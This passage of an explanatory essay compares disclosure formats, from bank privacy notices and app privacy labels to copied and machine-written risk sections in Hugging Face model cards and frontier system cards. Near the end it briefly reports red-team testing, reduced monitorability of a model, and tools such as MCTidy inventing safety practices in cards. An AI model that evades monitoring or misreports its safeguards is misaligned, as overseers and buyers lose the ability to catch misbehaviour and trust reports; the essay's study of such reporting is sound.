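Even with the table, people gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones about what a bank would still share after they had opted out of everything they could. Some chose the bank that shared more because it offered more opt-outs. Only 17% of them liked the idea of banks sharing their information with outside companies, compared with 32% of the others who chose that bank. Levy and Hastak conclude that many had probably mistaken a long list of opt-outs for a sign of privacy. In the test, a bank offered more opt-outs because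 it shared more. A buyer could make the same mistake with an AI disclosure that lists many safeguards, since a product with more hazards needs more safeguards.

Participants rated all four styles about equally easy to understand, so an opinion survey would have missed the differences. According to the FTC's *Financial Privacy Notice*, the agencies later cut the form to a single sheet after companies complained about its length, and moved the opt-out instructions to the first page.

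### Comparing thousands of banks by program

Because the form is uniform, a program can read it. Some records of AI evaluations are also designed to be machine-readable. Cranor, Leon and Ur (2016) wrote software that searched the web for the notices of 19,329 financial institutions, found standardised ones for 6,191 and put their answers into a database. They also built a website where customers could compare banks in their area.

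The software found about 100 institutions whose answers conflicted with the law. They reported sharing data for purposes that customers have a legal right to limit, but said customers could not limit this sharing. Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies* (2016) quotes the paper on an earlier, smaller search, after which the researchers contacted 24 institutions with similar problems. Some replied that their notices misstated their actual practices.

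A program can find such errors in seconds because it only has to check for a forbidden pair of answers. It would not detect a bank that wrongly answered "No" throughout, because those answers would be consistent with each other and with the law.

Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, repeated the analysis about ten years later with 2,002 notices from the largest American banks. Nearly all the banks that had to offer an opt-out under the federal law now did so. Compliance was much worse with a newer California law, which specifies what companies must disclose but not the format. Of 45 banks that acknowledged selling or sharing personal information as that law defines it, 22 did not provide the required opt-out. The standard form may have helped by prompting every bank to address opt-outs, though banks have also had much longer to comply with the federal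 law.

The form does distinguish between banks, but some rows do so better than others:

| Reason for sharing | Banks answering "Yes" |
|---|---|
| The bank's own marketing | 77% |
| Joint marketing with other financial companies | 44% |
| Marketing by companies under the same ownership | 16% |
| Marketing by unrelated companies | 3% |

A customer learns little from a "No" in the last row, since almost every bank gives the same answer. A customer who cares about privacy would want to know about the 65 banks that answered "Yes".

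### When "No" covers less than readers think

Xian and colleagues also compared each bank's form with its other privacy policies. Of the 1,860 banks that answered "No" to sharing for marketing by unrelated companies, 494 (27%) disclosed related sharing in those policies. Of these, 140 shared personal information for marketing, 195 allowed outside companies to place marketing cookies (small files that track visitors) and 17 acknowledged selling data.

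Most of these banks had probably filled in the form correctly. The form covers only personal information connected with financial products, which excludes much of what a bank collects through its website. The row also covers only sharing for the other company's marketing, so a bank can answer "No" and still give data to an advertising firm that promotes the bank. These limits come from the legal definitions, and a customer who reads "No" is unlikely to know about them.

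The 27% figure includes some weak cases. The most common disclosure, made by 333 banks, was that they used cookies for analytics, and letting an outside firm count visitors doesn't necessarily help anyone with marketing. But Xian and colleagues also found outside marketing cookies on 1,252 bank websites, and only 184 of those banks mentioned such cookies in any policy.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had already found that the form gives only a limited view of what information banks collect and with whom they share it. GAO's *Consumer Privacy* (2020) recommended that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau update the form. The bureau replied that this would probably require a joint rule with several other agencies, and in April 2025 it said that any action would depend on its leadership's priorities. When a standard form is outdated, every bank's customers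 are misinformed until the regulators agree on a new one, whereas a bank can correct its own notice at any time.

### Nutrition labels for privacy

Outside banking, most American companies write their privacy policies in whatever format they like. A typical internet user would need about 244 hours a year to read the policies of the websites they visit, according to an estimate cited in *Fighting the Fog* by Chen, Fang and colleagues. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University therefore designed a "nutrition label" for privacy, a standard table modelled partly on food labels and the work to develop the bank form.

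Kelley, Bresee and colleagues (2009) developed the label with two focus groups, then tested how accurately and quickly 24 people found information with it in a laboratory. In 2010, the same group ran a larger online study comparing the label with other formats, including "layered" notices, which put a short summary before the full policy. Crompton (2010) reports in *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* that the standardised table did best.

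Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the drafting techniques that lawmakers and consumer groups recommend, along with warning boxes that point out the terms readers would least expect. The abstract of their working paper, reproduced in *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015), describes a survey experiment whose measures included people's willingness to disclose personal information. They concluded that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016).

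Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, and he and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that matched their expectations. They circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. This made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the result.

Both findings can be right, partly because people can find a fact without acting on it. Someone may learn from a label that an app shares their location and install it anyway because their friends use it. But this explains only part of the conflict, since Ben-Shahar and Chilton also found that simpler notices did not inform people any better.

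The rest of the difference probably comes from the participants' tasks. Participants in the label studies had to look at the notice to find answers. People deciding whether to answer a survey can ignore a clear notice as easily as an obscure one. The label studies therefore show how well a format works for people who are already looking for the information, which most customers are not.

Privacy information can change behaviour when people see it while comparing products. Slides from the University of Chicago describe an experiment in which researchers paid people to shop online with their own credit cards and let them keep any money left over. When the search results included privacy information that was easy to compare, many participants paid more to buy from a shop with better privacy. Cranor (2013) describes role-playing studies in which showing people a privacy label while they were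 choosing an app affected which one they picked, though a familiar brand or a good rating weakened the effect.

An AI safety grade would therefore probably influence more buyers if it appeared in the catalogue where they compare products than if they had to look for it in a system card. The grade would also have to be correct, since a prominent label that is wrong can steer people toward the wrong product.

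### Labels that developers fill in themselves

An earlier system called P3P showed what can go wrong when companies describe their own practices. Websites published their privacy practices in a code that browsers could read and act on. Crompton wrote in 2010 that Microsoft's Internet Explorer still relied on P3P "even if most websites ignore it or abuse it". The University of Chicago slides show that Facebook supplied an English sentence instead of the code, stating that it had no P3P policy.

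Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. Developers choose from a list of 32 kinds of data, such as email address or precise location, and give one or more of six purposes for collecting each. They must also report data that goes to other companies through their app. Apple did not check every label. CPO Magazine called the arrangement an "honor system" after journalists found apps that sent device identifiers to outside networks even though their developers claimed they shared no personal data.

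Xiao, Li and colleagues checked the labels on a much larger scale in *Lalaine*. Their software ran each app on an iPhone for three minutes, tapping buttons and recording what the app sent over the internet. A machine-learning model then used clues such as the data's destination to infer why the app sent it, and the software compared the results with the label.

Of the 5,102 apps that they fully tested, 3,423 (67%) had at least one fault in their labels, and some had several:

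| Fault | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app sent data that the label omitted | 3,281 |
| The label gave a wrong purpose | 1,628 |
| The label gave only some of the purposes | 677 |

The 67% figure covers only apps that were more likely to have problems, either because their code could access certain kinds of sensitive data or because their labels conflicted with their privacy policies. In a sample of 400 from the remaining apps, 9.75% had faulty labels. Applying each group's rate to all the apps in that group gives an estimate of about 42% for the 366,685 apps in the researchers' collection.

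That is a rough estimate, and the true figure may be higher. The software often could not log in to an app or reach all of its screens. When the researchers examined 81 apps by hand, they found faulty labels on 64, while the software flagged only 49.

Some of the mistakes make an app look better than it is. For example, 347 apps listed "App Functionality" as the purpose for data they used for advertising, and 140 described precise location data as coarse. Xiao and colleagues suspect that some developers mislabelled data to attract users, but carelessness could produce the same mistakes.

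Many developers also did not know what data their apps were collecting. They build apps partly from other companies' ready-made code, which may send data to those companies. In games, 97% of the data missing from labels went to third parties. Some suppliers publish instructions on what to put in the label, but Li and colleagues found in 2022 that iOS developers were unaware of them. Xiao and colleagues also found problems in the instructions for 11 of the 18 popular pieces of third-party code they examined. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model will have similar trouble describing the chatbot's risks if that developer's documentation is wrong.

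Apple's categories caused confusion too. One of them is "Other Diagnostic Data", and Apple defined some others only by example. Xiao and colleagues found that 376 apps may have omitted one common identifier because their developers didn't realise it counted as a "Device ID". Fixed fields make answers comparable only if the people filling them in interpret them the same way.

These errors also penalise honest developers. If two apps collect the same data and only one developer reports all of it, a careful customer will choose the app with the incomplete label. The same could happen with AI disclosures if one company looks hard for failures and reports them while its competitor does little testing.

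One remedy is to generate part of the label from the app's code. Gardner and colleagues built a tool that analyses the code and then guides the developer through questions about the rest. Dividing the work this way makes sense because software is much better at detecting that data leaves the phone than at working out why. In tests, Xiao and colleagues' software identified the kind of data with 99.8% precision, but it recognised only 68% of the cases in which the purpose was to personalise the product. Apple also asks whether a company links the data to a user's identity. This often happens on the company's own servers, where it can't be observed from the phone, so Xiao and colleagues did not try to check that part of the label.

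### Measuring vague wording

Free-text policies have a different weakness, since a company can write a sentence so vague that almost no practice would contradict it. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a way to score this vagueness so that companies could improve their drafting and regulators could find poor policies by program. Slides on the project, AJBM's *Usable Privacy Policies* (2017), sort vague terms into four categories:

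| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Condition | as needed, necessary, appropriate |
| Generality | generally, mostly, typically |
| Modality | may, might, could |
| Quantity | some, certain, most |

The researchers showed people pairs of sentences and asked which described the company's practices more clearly. One pair was "We share your personal information as needed" and "We generally may share some of your personal information." They turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from paired comparisons. If phrase A has a score of *a* and phrase B a score of *b*, then

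> chance that a reader finds A vaguer than B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ).

When two phrases have equal scores, readers are evenly split on which is vaguer. If one phrase scores 1 point higher, about 73% of readers should find it vaguer. The scores can also show how much vaguer a sentence becomes when a writer combines several vague terms, as in "We may generally collect some information as needed". The slides advise writers to avoid combinations with words such as "generally".

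Vague wording can put customers off. In the surveys behind *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (2016), people who judged short scenarios were less willing to share their information when the descriptions were vaguer. The surveys drew attention to the wording, so the effect is probably smaller among customers who don't read the policy. But companies benefit from vagueness because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a specific statement may restrict what they can do with the data later. Lawyers who draft risk factors have a similar reason to write "a key supplier" instead of naming the supplier.

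The answers in the bank form's table are mostly "Yes" or "No", which leaves little room for vague wording, but banks still use it elsewhere. Xian and colleagues found 115 banks that promised not to share information "except as permitted by law", or words to that effect. This promise is boilerplate because any bank that obeys the law could truthfully make it, however much information it shares.

Of those 115 banks, 96 (83%) reported on the form that they shared data for at least one of the four marketing purposes. The proportion among all the banks in the study was at least 82%, so the phrase gives a customer almost no information about how much a bank shares. A program that searched only for words like "may", "some" and "generally" would miss the phrase.

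Sixty-four banks made the much stronger promise to share data only as "required" by law, though 42 of them also used the looser phrase. More than 80% of the 64 shared data for at least one of the marketing purposes, none of which the law requires. Some of these promises may cover only certain kinds of data, but a customer could easily read them as applying to everything.

California's privacy law requires specific disclosures but lets companies choose the wording. Chen and colleagues examined the policies of 95 of the most popular US websites. The companies had mostly tailored the required sections to their own activities instead of copying boilerplate, but they interpreted the legal terms differently. Many stated that they did not "sell" personal information, while others with apparently similar practices acknowledged that theirs might count as a sale. In a survey of 364 Californians, these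 inconsistencies made it harder for respondents to work out what companies did with their data.

The policies were bespoke, but readers still could not compare them reliably. Bradley's *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* proposes standard meanings for common privacy terms, which would let companies keep writing their own text. This would help regulators and lawyers, who can look up a definition, more than it would help ordinary customers. For example, California's definition of "sell" already includes giving another company data in exchange for something valuable other than money, but a customer who doesn't know this may think "we do not sell your data" means only that nobody paid money for it.

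## Copied and machine-written risk sections in model cards

Developers who write model cards have even more freedom than companies under California's privacy law. Hugging Face, the website with the largest public collection of AI models, doesn't require a card to have any particular content, so developers can leave the risk section blank, copy it from another card or have a language model write it.

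Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, downloaded all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and related subjects. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had one. Of those sections, 96% were exact copies of another card's, leaving 2,672 distinct sections.

### Blank forms and copied text

The 96% figure overstates how much developers copy from one another. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao et al., 2025), a second paper on the same download, reports that 52,983 of the "risk sections" were an unfilled default template asking for details of the risks. Only 9,668 cards described any risks. About 7,000 of those (72%) repeated another card's text, so copying is still the norm among developers who do describe risks.

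| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 17% | 14% |
| Cards that describe any risks | 13% to 16% | 2% |
| Cards with risk text not copied from another card | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The 2022 figure is a range because the paper gives two totals for that year, 1,000 apart. Between the two dates, the share of cards with a risk section fell slightly, but the share that described any risks fell much further, because the number of cards grew 14-fold while the number describing risks only about doubled.

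*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the results of a program that extracted standard fields from the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The program found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. Nearly every model had an entry in the description field, but only 211 of the entries (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text.

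Some of these figures are probably too low. The program found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports explicit text on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes another sample of 100 cards, of which about 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. A buyer looking at well-known models will therefore usually find some text on risk or safety. Erfan and colleagues checked whether fields had content but not whether developers had copied it, so their count doesn't update the 2024 figures on copying.

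### Why developers reuse risk text

Most new models are modified versions of existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, each starting with a base model. A developer might fine-tune a base model (train it further on new data) or quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who modify models often keep the original risk section. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) gives the example of a quantized version of Meta's Llama 2, whose card combines text from the original card with text about the new version.

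Writing a new section is also hard work with little reward. Developers who helped design RiskRAG said they usually focused on the technical parts of a card and overlooked the risks. Even experienced researchers struggle to predict how a model will cause harm, and someone who quantized a model over a weekend may have no test results to report.

Risk text copied from a parent model's card can still be true. DistilBERT, a small language model derived from Google's BERT, has gender and racial biases similar to BERT's, and both cards mention them. A quantized model probably keeps most of its parent's weaknesses. Copying is riskier for a fine-tuned model because the new training may have removed a weakness or added one.

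A buyer who finds the same risk section on two models can't tell whether the models share those weaknesses or the second developer never checked, and can't use the section to choose between them. As with company filings, keeping the old wording helps readers only if they can see what is new. A link to the parent model's card, followed by a list of what the developer changed and retested, would be shorter and more informative than a copied section.

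Original text can be as uninformative as copied text. Rao and colleagues found generic warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Other developers reported weaknesses that a user can test for or work around, such as a model performing poorly on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) or at recognising fear when classifying emotions.

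Copying also spreads what developers overlook. Malicious use accounts for only 4% of the risks in the cards but 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The database draws on news reports, so it probably overrepresents dramatic frauds relative to dull errors. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that developers write about how a model fails but seldom about what people will do with it.

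### How RiskRAG composes a report

RiskRAG drafts a risk report from other models' cards and from past incidents. Its name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model then writes from them. Rao and colleagues designed it with 16 AI developers, who asked for concrete uses, priorities and ways to reduce each risk.

The program takes a description of the new model and looks for the most similar entries among the 649 incidents and the 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections. To measure similarity, it converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Rao and colleagues set the version used in the reader studies to retrieve ten cards.

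The language model GPT-4o then extracts the risks and rewrites them in a standard form that starts with a verb, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". It drops risks that don't fit the new model and adapts others. For example, if a card lists neglect of cultures that don't use English as a risk, and the new model was trained on Chinese text, GPT-4o changes this to neglect of cultures that don't use Chinese.

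A separate tool proposes realistic uses for the model, and RiskRAG keeps the four most likely. It then assigns each risk to the uses it could affect and attaches mitigations from similar models' cards. Risks rank higher if they affect more of the four uses or came from a real incident. The ranking doesn't account for how severe or frequent a harm would be, so a minor harm could rank above a disastrous one.

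RiskRAG lists things that went wrong with similar models, but it doesn't test the model itself. Its report is a good starting point for a developer deciding what to test, but publishing it without that testing would be an elaborate form of copying.

Rao and colleagues checked whether the program could reproduce the risks listed in 215 popular cards. When given ten retrieved cards, it recovered 75% of them, but only 20% of the risks it produced matched anything in the original card. They argue that many of the unmatched risks were real ones the developers had left out, and their own reading of ten cards supports this. However, a fixed list of common complaints about AI, such as bias and factual errors, might also have recovered many of the listed risks. A comparison with such a list would show how much the search for similar models contributes.

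### What readers did with the reports

In the first of two reader studies, 50 AI developers imagined wanting to use a chatbot to screen job applicants. Each read one report, either RiskRAG's or the risk sections of an original model card, and wrote an email asking a manager to approve the model. They rated that report, and then one of the other kind about a different model, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

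| Statement about the report | Original card | RiskRAG | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a wide range of risks | 3.40 | 4.46 | Yes |
| Offers clear ways to reduce risks | 3.08 | 4.08 | Yes |
| Explains risks in a way that is easy to understand | 3.75 | 4.17 | No |
| Is relevant to the use in the task | 4.04 | 4.27 | No |

The developers preferred RiskRAG's report by 74% to 26%. They also rated its information as more reliable, although they could not check it and nobody had tested the models to produce it. One developer felt the original card was "actually hiding information about its risks". A long, well-organised report can evidently win readers' trust whether or not its contents are correct.

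The second study asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media company. In one task, the model would describe photographs for web pages, and in the other it would write subtitles from speech. Participants first chose a model based on short descriptions, then read about a past incident and saw either RiskRAG's reports or the original risk sections. They could then change their choice and had to explain it. Each participant did one task with RiskRAG's reports and the other with the original sections.

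Three of the researchers scored the explanations by counting the risks and mitigations and rating the quality of the argument. Developers did better on all three measures with RiskRAG, with p-values between 0.011 and 0.041 (a p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the reports had no effect). Designers named more risks (p = 0.016) and made better arguments (p = 0.001). Media professionals also improved, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

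RiskRAG's report had a small effect on participants' choices. After reading it, 82% of developers switched models, compared with 76% after the original card, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues interpret the larger fall as a sign of more careful thinking.

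The study could not show that anyone chose better, because the researchers deliberately paired models so that there was no right answer. The scoring also favoured RiskRAG, because two of the three measures counted the risks and mitigations readers mentioned, and RiskRAG gave them a longer list to draw on.

Preferences were weaker than in the first study. Roughly 73 of the 115 participants preferred RiskRAG (58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals). Many of them liked its "heatmap", a coloured grid of risks and uses. Some who chose the original card thought continuous text explained the risks more fully.

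These studies can't separate the effect of wording from the effects of other differences. RiskRAG's reports had a different layout from the original cards, covered more risks, added mitigations and organised the material around uses. Any of these changes could explain the results, and length alone could explain some of them.

An experiment on wording would have to keep the facts, layout and length the same. Both versions of the invented chatbot's risk section would report the same failure counts for long conversations and for the other tests, but one would put them into a stock sentence and the other would explain them in a sentence written for the purpose. Readers would then decide whether to use the chatbot for long support calls. If 60% of readers gave a sound answer with one version and 75% with the other, the experiment would need about 150 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting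 the difference. The drug trials that replaced "common" with a figure were closer to this design than RiskRAG's studies were.

### Programs that fill in the whole card

CardGen, the 2024 system that answers 31 standard questions about each model, was an early attempt to automate the whole model card. It has little source material when a developer has published neither a research paper nor a code page. Only 40 of the 294 human-written cards used to judge it included any text on risks. Rao and colleagues report that RiskRAG scored higher than CardGen on those 40, but they rewrote the reference text in RiskRAG's format before scoring RiskRAG, so the two scores aren't comparable.

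*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test built from 2,541 sets of documents. Each set has a research paper, a code page and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Ten language models wrote cards from the paper alone. Other language models then rated a sample of the cards from 1 to 5 on measures including faithfulness (how well the sources support the text).

| Model | Faithfulness of model cards | Share of the expected fields it filled |
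|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.50 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.97 | 73% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.08 | 18% |

A faithfulness score doesn't measure what a card leaves out. GPT-5-Mini was rarely wrong, partly because it wrote so little. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness, although the best model led on both. That model had an advantage because it had also selected the evidence for the reference cards used to measure completeness. All ten models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

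The models did worst on the fields most relevant to risk. On average, they filled more than 70% of the expected content in fields such as model details and performance, but less than half under ethical considerations, which papers often cover only briefly. When the sources lacked the needed information, three draft-writing models from different companies tended to produce similar placeholder text. Language models can therefore generate boilerplate without copying sentences from existing cards.

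Toma and colleagues tested two tools on 48 popular models with unusually long and detailed cards. The first, MCTidy, uses a language model to sort an existing card's text into a standard template without adding anything. It kept 93.8% of the information in the median card and 47.9% in the worst. The lost information included tips on using the models.

It also added material despite its instructions. About 10% of all sections contained invented or misread content, compared with 31% of the sections on intended users and 31% of those on ethical considerations. It often expanded the list of users to something like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards, it pasted the template's description of the ethics section into that section. For a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original card.

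Toma and colleagues consider such additions a minimal risk because they were vague and easy to correct. This seems to underestimate the risk, since a buyer might rely on an invented safety practice more than on any other line in the card. They measured error as the share of characters an editor has to change, and the median was only 1%. This measure can also underestimate the risk, because a false sentence about safety can be very short.

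The second tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from a model's files and any associated paper. It has to cite a source for everything and write "Insufficient information" when it finds none. A jury of language models found factual errors in 22 of the 48 cards, or nearly half. Each of those 22 had one to three faulty sections, for a total of about 31. Since a card has roughly 34 sections, only about 2% of all sections were faulty.

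The true rate could be higher or lower. One of the two main jurors was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had written the cards, and a section counted as wrong only if two jurors agreed. Nobody confirmed by hand that the flagged statements were false. The errors fell into three groups:

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The card contradicts its source | 60% | Wrong dataset sizes or training settings |
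| The tool guessed | 23% | It inferred a model's language specialism from its name |
| The citation doesn't support the text | 17% | The sources conflict, or the jury could not find the file |

About half of the last group may not be the tool's fault, because the researchers had removed or shortened some files before giving them to the jury.

### What checking against sources catches

Machine-written text can be false yet specific enough to look like the work of someone who knows the product. MCGenie generated a statement that a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, splits sound into 80 frequency channels, and cited the research paper. The configuration file for that version gives 128. RiskRAG once generated a warning that a model could create misleading images, although the model could only describe images.

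Other sentences sound specific but would fit almost any product. Suppose a language model writes about the invented chatbot, and an editor compares four of its sentences with the test log:

| Sentence | Fault | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Five of 40 long conversations produced harmful content." | None | The sentence is correct |
| "Eight of 40 long conversations produced harmful content." | Specific and false | The number was five |
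| "Safeguards may weaken over extended, multi-turn interactions." | Fits many chatbots | Nothing that contradicts it |
| "The developer has since tightened its filter for long conversations." | Unsupported | Nothing either way |

An editor who checks the sentences against the log will easily catch the second. They will catch the fourth only if they treat missing evidence as an error, which is a sensible rule for any claim about a safeguard. The third passes, though it is much less useful than the first.

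Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this check. An editor model compared three drafts with the original documents, removed unsupported claims and combined the rest. On a five-point scale, one human judge rated the longest unedited drafts 3.71 and the edited cards 4.36 or 4.48, depending on the editor. A second judge's ratings rose from 2.97 to 3.80 or 3.67. Some of the gain may have come from combining drafts or using larger models as editors.

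A source check also depends on choosing the right source. Anyone who compared the Whisper card only with the paper it cited would have approved the wrong figure. For BLOOM, another language model, MCGenie gave the vocabulary size correctly as 250,880 but cited both the configuration file and a paper that lists 250,680. The settings a product runs with should therefore take precedence over a paper about the product, and a test log over a summary of the test.

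A developer can find generic sentences by comparing a draft with other products' cards. Rao and colleagues similarly removed near-duplicate risks from their catalogue, using one program to compare wording and another to compare meaning. A matching sentence isn't necessarily useless, since two models can share a weakness, but matches show the developer where to add a test result or delete a line.

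Neither check detects a risk that is missing from both the draft and the sources. Of the 48 original human-written cards, 45 included caveats. MCGenie found enough information to write caveats for only 36 of the models, probably because some of what developers know about a model's faults is missing from its files.

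## How frontier system cards describe red-team findings

Most developers on Hugging Face publish too little about risk, but the companies with the most capable models run so many tests that they struggle to summarise them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used panels of weapons specialists, a 16-hour exercise with biologists, and automated tests, and it also monitored the model's work inside the company. Many readers of the system card will mainly want to know whether the model could help somebody build a weapon and whether it behaves better than its predecessor.

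System cards report their findings in three kinds of passage. Verdicts state whether the model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, and tables and charts give scores from automated tests. Accounts of human testing describe what people saw when they tried to misuse the model or put it to work. The examples below come from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.

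| Passage | Short quotation | Repeated from the previous card? | Number of tests and an interval? | Describes failures? | Separates the model from the last one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on new biological weapons, Mythos 5.1 | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Same verdict | No | Yes, in the reasons given | Barely |
| Overall capability score, Mythos 5.1 | "slightly above Claude Opus 5" | Same index, new figures | Yes | No | Not reliably |
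| METR's outside assessment, Mythos 5.1 | "still below expert-level" | Written about this model | Number of tasks only | Yes | Yes, on one task |
| Summary of oversight, GPT-6 Astra | "monitorability has decreased" | Reports a change | No | Yes | Yes |

Monitorability is roughly how easily an overseer can catch misbehaviour by watching what a model writes and does. OpenAI gives no figures in its sentence about it, but still discloses that the new model is less monitorable than the old one.

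### Verdicts that recur from release to release

Near the start of each card, Anthropic usually compares the new model with the best one it already has:

| Card (2026) | Model | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | "does not advance the capability frontier" |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | "does not advance our capability frontier" |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | "not more capable overall than our most capable general-access model" |
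| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving" |

The May and June phrases are nearly identical, and the July one means much the same. In the September card, Anthropic explains that it may skip its most laborious tests for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. These tests include uplift trials, which measure how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. To readers who know this policy, "does not advance the frontier" can therefore also mean that Anthropic tested the model less.

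Anthropic called Sonnet 5's alignment risk (the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend) very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". For a customer replacing an older Sonnet model, that comparison is more informative than the stock verdict that the risk is very low.

Regular readers of system cards have noticed how similar they are from one model to the next. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June 9 card, covers the parts that had changed little only briefly, because the reviewer had already gone through "very similar documents" for three earlier models.

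Reusing a document's structure can also attach a true statement to the wrong product. Two days after publishing the June 9 card, Anthropic corrected the labels on figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". The label matters because the two have different safeguards. In April, Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card because an older model, Opus 4.6, had produced it. The company lists such corrections, with their dates, at the front of each card.

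None of this shows that software wrote the cards, because a person updating last month's file will produce the same repeated phrases and mislabelled charts. Anthropic writes as "we" and credits outside testers with their own parts. It does declare a role for its model in checking the work, in a section of the September card headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Language models also grade some of the tests. These roles are narrower than writing the verdicts, which Anthropic presents as its own judgement.

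### Crossed, not crossed, or somewhere between

A threshold verdict works like templated wording, except that people apply the rule. Before testing, the company fixes the possible answers: the model has crossed the threshold, it hasn't, or the company cannot rule out that it has. Staff then choose one after weighing a large amount of varied evidence. Anthropic defines its thresholds in words, so its staff have to make this choice by judgment rather than calculation.

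Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

| Threshold | Verdict on Mythos 5.1 | What Anthropic did |
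|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | "may cross" | Applied the protections for a model that has crossed |
| CB-2 | Not crossed | Restricted some biology research anyway |
| Cyberattacks without human help (Tier 2) | Not reached, but closer | Added blocks on harmful uses |

Anthropic's version of "cannot rule out" is the CB-1 verdict. The company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as if they do. The hedge disappears in the executive summary, where the company judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company warns customers that the newer model's abilities could be misused to "create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". Here the shorter texts are more alarming than the long one, which is the safer way to err. The company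 also writes on the product page that it tests its models "to ensure they meet Anthropic's standards", which is boilerplate that any developer could use.

A company can sensibly add protections while believing that the model is probably below the threshold. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 20 times as costly as protecting a harmless one. If p is the chance that the model has crossed, protection is worth having when

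> 20 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. "Not crossed" could therefore stand for a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and the right safeguards would differ. A reader learns more about the company's real estimate from what it did than from the verdict. In the case of CB-2, the restrictions on research suggest that the company thought the chance was worth worrying about, and its summary admits to "some uncertainty".

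OpenAI has also given the plainest answer, making Astra the first model it has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. That rating gives little information about how far Astra exceeds the threshold.

A fourth answer came in September, when Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated (models were scoring too near the top for it to measure them) and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but by discounting a score inside a range it had set, Anthropic showed that a score in that range doesn't determine its verdict, and outsiders can't tell what would.

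In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules on catastrophic risks) that puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the April card. Overall assessments fit the evidence better, though "low" and "very low" are fixed phrases too.

### The biology verdict on Mythos 5.2

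Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on November 9. The company again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, quotes the evidence at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agrees with the decision but doubts the method behind it.

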